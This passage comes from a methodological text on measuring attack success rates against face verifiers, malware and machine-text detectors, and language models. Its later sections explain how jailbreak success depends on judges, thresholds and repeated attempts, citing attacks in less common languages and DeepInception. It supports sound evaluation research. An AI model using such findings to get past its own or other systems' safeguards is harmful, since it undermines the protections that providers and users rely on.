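A similarity shift cannot be converted into a success rate without more information, as Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge. One attack on the invented system might raise every impostor score by 0.20, while another raises half of them by 0.40 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both have an average shift of 0.20, but at a FAR of 0.001 the first succeeds 13.8% of the time and the second 41.0%.

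*How Private is Private?* compared average dissimilarity with dodging success for the face-disguising methods it tested. The two measures broadly agreed, with a rank correlation between 0.77 and 0.80 at three FARs, but there were clear exceptions. G²Face had a higher dissimilarity score than PGD (0.210 compared with 0.113), but at a FAR of 0.01 it succeeded on 0.2% of faces, while PGD succeeded on 7.8%.

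Shifts are also hard to compare between recognition models, because some spread their scores more widely than others. On whole photographs, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a standard deviation in impostor scores of 0.073 on IR152 and 0.160 on FaceNet, so a shift of 0.05 is about 0.7 standard deviations on IR152 and 0.3 on FaceNet. Dividing shifts by the standard deviation makes them easier to compare, but does not show how many scores cross a threshold.

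### The smallest successful alteration

A tester can also remove the perturbation budget and ask how much an attacker has to change each photograph. For impersonation, the smallest successful alteration to photograph i is:

dᵢ(τ) = min ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ such that s(x′, r) ≥ τ

For attacks with no limit on how far they can perturb an input, Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting the mean or median distance, or preferably the whole curve of success rate against distance. Such attacks should always succeed eventually, so their success rate alone is uninformative.

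This measure involves no threshold for an ordinary image classifier, but for a face verifier it depends on the threshold τ, as the formula shows. The invented system's threshold is 0.283 for an FAR of 0.01 and 0.525 for an FAR of one in a million. Suppose an unaltered impostor pair scores 0.05 and each unit of alteration raises the score by 0.5. Impersonation then takes 0.47 units at the first threshold and 0.95 at the second. For a genuine pair that starts at 0.60 and loses 0.5 per unit, dodging takes 0.63 units at the first threshold and 0.15 at the second. A tester should therefore report the distances at several thresholds, as with success rates.

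The median can hide easy targets. For example, one set of five photographs might need alterations of 0.1, 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, while the photographs in another set of five all need 0.9. The first set has the higher median, 1.0, but an attacker limited to alterations of 0.1 would succeed on two of its photographs and on none in the second set.

A weak search also gives distances that are too large. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that compresses photographs before the model sees them. A simple one-step attack needed a median alteration of 2.46 for dodging, far more than the 0.73 to 1.53 it needed on their undefended models. The stronger Carlini–Wagner attack needed only 0.75, which is within the range that the same attack needed on undefended models.

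### Expected performance and spoofability

A different approach keeps the threshold but derives it from stated assumptions about attacks. Chingovska and colleagues argue that a system tuned only to reject ordinary impostors is needlessly vulnerable to spoofs. They combine the two kinds of false acceptance in one rate:

FAR_ω = ω × ASR + (1 − ω) × FAR

Here ω is the share of illegitimate attempts that are attacks, or the relative cost of accepting an attack. A second weight, β, sets the importance of false acceptances compared with false rejections. The threshold is the value of τ that minimises the following difference on the development set:

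|β × FAR_ω(τ) − (1 − β) × FRR(τ)|

The tester then applies that threshold to the test set and calculates the weighted error rate:

WER = β × FAR_ω + (1 − β) × FRR

Plotting this error against ω, with β fixed, gives the expected performance and spoofability curve. The table shows how ω changes the threshold in the invented system when β is 0.5 and genuine scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

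| Attacks among illegitimate attempts (ω) | Threshold | Impersonation ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 82.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.359 | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.423 | 38.5% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0.470 | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 0.489 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The threshold in the second row gives this system a FAR of 0.001. If false acceptances and false rejections are weighted equally, an operator who chose that FAR by convention would be acting as if about one in a hundred illegitimate attempts were an attack.

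Chingovska and colleagues tested four face verification systems on printed photographs, digital photographs and videos shown to a camera. With ω set to 0, so that thresholds were chosen as if there were no attacks, the systems accepted between 88.5% and 95.0% of the spoofs. A system called GJet accepted the most at this setting, but for larger values of ω it accepted the fewest and had the lowest combined error. When they added three spoof detectors to each system, none accepted more than 6% of spoofs, even with ω set to 0.

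Pooling attacks with ordinary impostors would let the make-up of the test set determine ω. If each of N people is compared with everyone else, and there is one attack for every genuine photograph, attacks make up 1/N of the pool. With 50 people, ω would be 2%, however common attacks are at the real entrance.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows ω before the system is in use. Chingovska and colleagues suggest that it is low at a supervised airport gate and higher on a phone that its owner unlocks alone. They also define the area under their curve, which averages the error over all values of ω. Some of those values are implausible, but a tester can limit the average to a chosen range.

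### Detection cost functions

Researchers who study speaker verification, the task of recognising people by voice, have long used detection cost functions. These add up the expected cost of each kind of error. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, extended the usual function to include spoofed voices. In the terms used for faces, the cost at a threshold τ is:

cost(τ) = C_rej π_gen FRR(τ) + C_imp π_imp FAR(τ) + C_att π_att ASR(τ)

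Each C is the cost of an error, and each π is the expected share of attempts from genuine users, ordinary impostors or attackers. The three shares add up to 1. Testers usually divide the result by the cost of accepting everyone or the cost of rejecting everyone, whichever is lower, so a score of 1 means that the system is no better than one that ignores the voice.

The best threshold minimises the total harm from errors. Suppose 1% of attempts on the invented system come from ordinary impostors, and wrongly accepting anyone does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine user. With no attackers, the best threshold is 0.283, at which an attack would succeed 92.8% of the time. If 1% of attempts are attacks, the best threshold rises to 0.397 and the ASR falls to 51.4%. If 5% are attacks, the best threshold is 0.472 and the ASR is 18.3%, but the system rejects 10.1% of genuine users.

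*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured the same effect by testing a detector of altered images at different false-positive rates (the shares of unaltered images wrongly flagged). If 1% of images were attacks, overall accuracy was 91.57% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 84.73% at a rate of 10%. If half were attacks, accuracy was higher at the 10% rate, at 90.93% compared with 81.60% at the 1% rate.

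Many papers report the minimum cost, which assumes that the operator has found the best threshold for the test data. *QBFF* (2026), which studies the detection of fake speech, also reports the actual cost at a threshold fixed in advance. The difference between the two is the cost added by using the fixed threshold instead of the best one. The paper assumes that 95% of recordings are genuine and assigns accepting a fake ten times the cost of rejecting a genuine recording. The detector should then accept a recording if its score is at least (0.05 × 10) / (0.95 × 1), or about 0.53, times as likely for genuine speech as for fake speech. If 20% of recordings were fake, the required ratio would be 2.5.

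In *t-EER*, Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that costs and attack frequencies can be hard to choose or feel arbitrary. They propose an alternative for systems that have one threshold for recognising the speaker and another for detecting spoofs. The measure is the error rate at the pair of thresholds where the system rejects genuine users, accepts ordinary impostors and accepts spoofs at the same rate. It does not depend on how frequent attacks are, but few organisations would choose to operate at those thresholds. Kinnunen and colleagues themselves generally favour stating the costs and frequencies openly.

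Even when the costs are stated, a single score is valid only under those assumptions. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), each set of costs and frequencies tested required a different threshold. A cost-weighted result should therefore come with the separate error rates, so that readers can apply their own weights. The same applies to the relative morph rate, which uses equal weights.

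### Why operators still need the attack success rate

A bank can use the ASR to estimate how many accounts an attacker could open. If the attacker tries 1,000 accounts once each and the ASR is 5%, the attacker will open about 50. The bank cannot estimate this from a similarity shift alone, because the same shift can produce different success rates at different thresholds. In the invented system, impersonation raises the average impostor score by 0.35, and the success rate is 92.9% at a FAR of 1 in 100 but 5.9% at a FAR of 1 in a million.

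Averaging over thresholds does not help the bank either, because the bank will use only one threshold. When an attack nearly always succeeds, about half the area under its ASR–FAR curve comes from FARs above 0.5, where the system would accept most strangers even without an attack.

Saturation is less of a problem for an operator than for a researcher. If 99% of attempts already succeed, a stronger attack can do little extra harm at that threshold. But success rates near 0% or 100% can badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether alignment weakens an attack, or whether one attack is stronger than another. For this reason, Parlayıcı and colleagues use the similarity shift to compare pipelines, and success rates at calibrated thresholds to judge how well the photographs protect people.

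### What a usable report must state

A tester who reports an attack success rate should give:

- **The denominator.** The report should say which attempts it counts, and whether they include pairs that the system already got wrong.
- **The attacker's goal.** Impersonation and dodging need separate results.
- **The perturbation budget.** This includes the norm and the pixel scale, or another limit if the attack does not use a norm.
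- **The threshold and its source.** The tester should print the value and explain which photographs it came from and how the software prepared them.
- **The measured FAR and FRR.** Both should come from unattacked pairs prepared in the same way as the attacked ones.
- **The number of impostor pairs.** The number of different people matters too, because pairs that share a person are not independent.
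- **The attempts allowed.** If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, three tries give the attacker a 14.3% chance.
- **Results at several thresholds.** The tester should say whether the attack ran again for each threshold or whether the results come from rescoring the same images.

For the invented system, a short report might read as follows:

At a threshold of 0.359, impersonation succeeded in 696 of 1,000 attempts. Each attempt had a different target, who did not match the attacker beforehand. The attacker had one try per target and could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. We set the threshold using one aligned photograph of each of 448 people, which gave 100,128 impostor pairs. On separate photographs prepared in the same way, the false acceptance rate (FAR) was 0.1% and the false rejection rate was 0.8%. The attack raised each score as far as it could without using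 the threshold. The same images succeeded 92.9% of the time at the threshold for a FAR of 1%, and 39.2% of the time at the threshold for a FAR of 0.01%.

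## Thresholds in attack success rates for other classifiers

Attack success rates for malware filters, text detectors and language models also depend on thresholds, but papers use the word for two different things. An operating threshold determines what the defended system lets through, and a stricter setting causes more false alarms. Evaluators use a scoring threshold to decide which results count as successful attacks, so changing it affects the reported rate but not the system.

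In face verification, the same similarity threshold can be used both to run the system and to score attacks on it. If an evaluator counts impersonations at a similarity of 0.36 and the system's operator also uses 0.36, the attack success rate applies to the real system. If the operator uses 0.42, then 0.36 is only a scoring threshold, and the success rate does not apply to the system as it is run.

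### Success at a fixed false positive rate

Some defences add a detector to a classifier. The detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and get past the detector with the same input. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, measure this with SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%:

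SR@N = (1/n) Σ 1{f(xᵢ′) = tᵢ and g(xᵢ′) ≤ φ_N}

Here n is the number of attacks, f is the classifier, tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants, g is the suspicion score, and φ_N is the threshold at which the detector rejects N% of harmless inputs. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the attacked inputs fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them, or that every attacked input fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%.

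An attacker trying to get past a detector wants a low score, as in dodging attacks on face verification. SR@50 therefore can't be higher than SR@5 for the same set of attacked inputs.

Bryniarski and colleagues report the attack success rate at two thresholds, where the detector rejects 5% (SR@5) and 50% (SR@50) of harmless inputs. Many earlier papers on detectors used 5%, and a defender might accept that rate, so SR@5 estimates how well the defence would work in use. Nobody would run a detector that rejects half of all harmless inputs, but SR@50 tests whether the detector can recognise attacks at all, even with such a high false positive rate.

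If every attacked input fools the classifier and the detector gives attacked and harmless inputs similar scores, SR@5 is 95% and SR@50 is 50%. An SR@50 of 80% would be worse than guessing, since the detector would reject 20% of attacks and 50% of harmless inputs. If SR@5 were 95% and SR@50 only 10%, the detector would separate attacked from harmless inputs well when it rejects 50% of harmless inputs, but no better than guessing when it rejects 5%.

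### The price of a threshold in false alarms

The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how many inputs arrive and who has to check them. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector of malicious Python packages and tested it on 37 days of releases to PyPI, the main public repository. Of these releases, 216 were malicious.

| False positive rate | Malicious releases found | False alarms per day |
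|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 83.3% | 21 |
| 10% | 90.7% | 247 |
| 30% | 96.3% | 743 |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to check malware alerts, and each alert takes about a minute. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, false alarms alone would take 15 minutes a week. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

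A company that checks only the packages it uses can tolerate a much lower threshold. Montaruli and colleagues applied a threshold set for a 10% false positive rate to 1,596 releases used by a large software company and got 46 false alarms, or 1.2 a day. The false positive rate on these releases was 2.9%, below the nominal 10%.

In tests on a separate dataset, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.3% of malicious packages but only 24.3% once an attacker had disguised them. Training the detector on disguised packages raised its detection rate for them to 86.8%. However, neither the repository nor the company would run the detector at a 1% false positive rate. The repository requires a lower rate, at which the detector would miss at least as many of the same disguised packages, while the company allows a higher rate, at which it would miss at most as many.

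*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) measured attack success at several decision thresholds, each set using harmless Windows programs. The attacks used malware that the detector had caught. Against one defended detector, they succeeded 40% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%.

Those three rates are measured on different sets of malware, because a lower threshold catches more files, so there are more to attack. Two detectors at the same false positive rate also catch different files, so Li and colleagues attacked only the files that all nine of their detectors caught. In one month's test, this left 97 files at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 270 at 1% and 453 at 2%. Using the same files makes the comparison between detectors fair, but these files are the easiest malware to detect. The weakest detector largely determines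 which files are included.

A shared set also doesn't show how much a defence reduces detection of unaltered malware. Against an attack that edits program files, the defence with the lowest average attack success rate (3.2%) caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware. Another defence had an attack success rate of 5.1% and caught 70.0%, about as much as the undefended detector. Most operators would prefer the second defence, despite its higher attack success rate.

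### Detectors of machine-written text

A threshold can be so strict that the attack success rate doesn't measure how well the attack works. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text at its default threshold of 0.5 and at 0.9999.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts flagged | 76.3% | 0% |
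| Unaltered machine text caught | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Attack success | 30% | 97% |

At the strict threshold, 98.8% of machine-written texts pass without any attack, so a success rate of 97% is not evidence that the attack helped. At the default threshold, the attack clearly has an effect, but the detector labels three quarters of the human-written texts as machine-written. Creanga and Dinu could not find a single threshold that worked well.

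In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set the thresholds of nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents. On other human documents, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in another, so the calibration held. At these thresholds, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of machine text that the Binoculars detector caught from 74% to 30%. The attack success rate is 70% of all the machine texts, or about 59% of those that Binoculars caught before the change, assuming the change exposed none of the texts it had missed.

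The 1% false positive rate held only for unaltered human writing. Honest authors also use grammar checkers and formatting tools, so Shill and Nandi made the same changes to human documents as to machine-written ones. After they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human documents in the first collection, and two detectors flagged all of those in the second.

This failure looks like robustness if testers alter only the machine text. For one simple detector, the chance that a machine text scored higher than a human one rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when only the machine text contained invisible characters, because the detector was reacting to the characters. When both kinds of text contained them, the chance was 0.576, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing the characters before scoring brought the detector's false positive rate back from 98.5% to 1.0%.

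*MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing text detectors, reports detection and attack success separately. It gives the share of machine text caught at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and an attack success rate based on how often an attack reverses a correct decision. Readers also need to know the threshold used for those decisions to interpret the attack success rate.

### Judges and scoring thresholds for language models

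A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model comply with a request that it should refuse. The model replies in free text, so researchers usually use an automatic judge to decide whether the reply counts as compliance. The judge may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges. The keyword judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second judge was a classifier that gave each reply a risk score, with a cut-off of 0.5. The third was the language model Qwen3, which followed written instructions and produced this score:

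score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the reply is. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A reply rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes. Counting scores of 0.5 or more would make the first reply a success too. The instructions also tell the judge to pick the higher rating when in doubt, which moves borderline replies above the threshold.

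Attacks that used less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% with the keyword judge, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. They ranked first among the eight attacks with the keyword judge and the classifier, but last with Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

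Qwen3 was not always the strictest judge. Another attack, DeepInception, had a success rate of 0% according to the classifier but 37.3% according to Qwen3. Nobody had checked Qwen3's judgments in this experiment against independent human labels, so the disagreement does not show which judge was right in general. The keyword judge was clearly wrong, however, about the replies that only translated the request.

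Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average:

reported ASR = hα + e(1 − α)

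In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The reported success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the balance of the judge's mistakes differs between the models. For the first model, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes. For the second, it counts 90% and 30%.

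If a tester knows h and e for each model, the formula can be reversed:

α = (reported ASR − e) / (h − e)

For the second model this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, the true rate. To find h and e, people must label a sample of replies from every model and every attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model. The correction matters most when attacks seldom work. If the true success rate is 1%, and a judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate would be 5.9%, and most of the counted successes would actually be failures.

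Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

An attack success rate can be misleading even with a perfect judge if the list of requests is poor. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests when simply asked. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break the provider's rules if answered, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate in that category is therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

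Some judges give different verdicts on the same reply when run again. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared counting an attack as successful after one harmful verdict with requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. A borderline reply that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time has a 35% chance of ten such verdicts in a row, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge, the two rules gave the same results.

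The attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, and Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds however many verdicts a tester requires. This is some evidence that making one judge stricter doesn't change the ranking, although they used as few as ten requests. Replacing the judge can change the ranking, as it did in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, where one attack moved from first to last.

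### Repeated attempts

Many jailbreak studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, and about a 98% chance in 400 tries.

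Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 replies per request, and another scored 31% with one. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. A method that gets many attempts should therefore have to beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

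Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it independently mistakes 1% of failed replies for successes, it will report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 failures each. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to a Llama 2 model 100 times, the keyword judge found a success for all 50 requests, and Qwen3 found one for half of them. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. With a single try per request, all three judges had reported zero. Repetition therefore exposed unsafe replies, but for fewer requests than the keyword judge reported.

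The same formula applies to a face verifier. Suppose it has a false acceptance rate of 0.001 and no lockout, a rule that blocks a user after a set number of failures. An ordinary impostor who keeps trying would have these chances of getting in:

| Tries | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 90 | 8.6% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

For a deliberate attacker, the probability p that a single try succeeds is the attack success rate at the operating threshold. If p is 1% and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten tries and 63.4% after 100.

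These figures assume that the tries are independent, but for a face verifier they often are not. If someone submits the same photograph 1,000 times to a model that always gives it the same score, the result never changes. New camera pictures vary in pose and lighting, but they still show the same face, so their scores are still related.

The false acceptance rate is also an average over many pairs of people. Suppose half of all impostors have a 0.2% chance per try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries only 43% of impostors will have got in, compared with the 63% the formula gives for the average. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of such differences in language models. As they made the replies more random, the average success rate on one try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for 49 tries rose because more requests went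 from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. The attack on Amazon's face comparison service, for example, used the scores from earlier queries to build its final image.

An operator can still set a limit without assuming that tries are independent. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success on its own, the chance of at least one success in K tries is at most K × 0.1%. A lockout after five failures therefore keeps an ordinary impostor's chance at or below 0.5% on average. It doesn't guarantee this against an attacker whose fifth image is better than the first.
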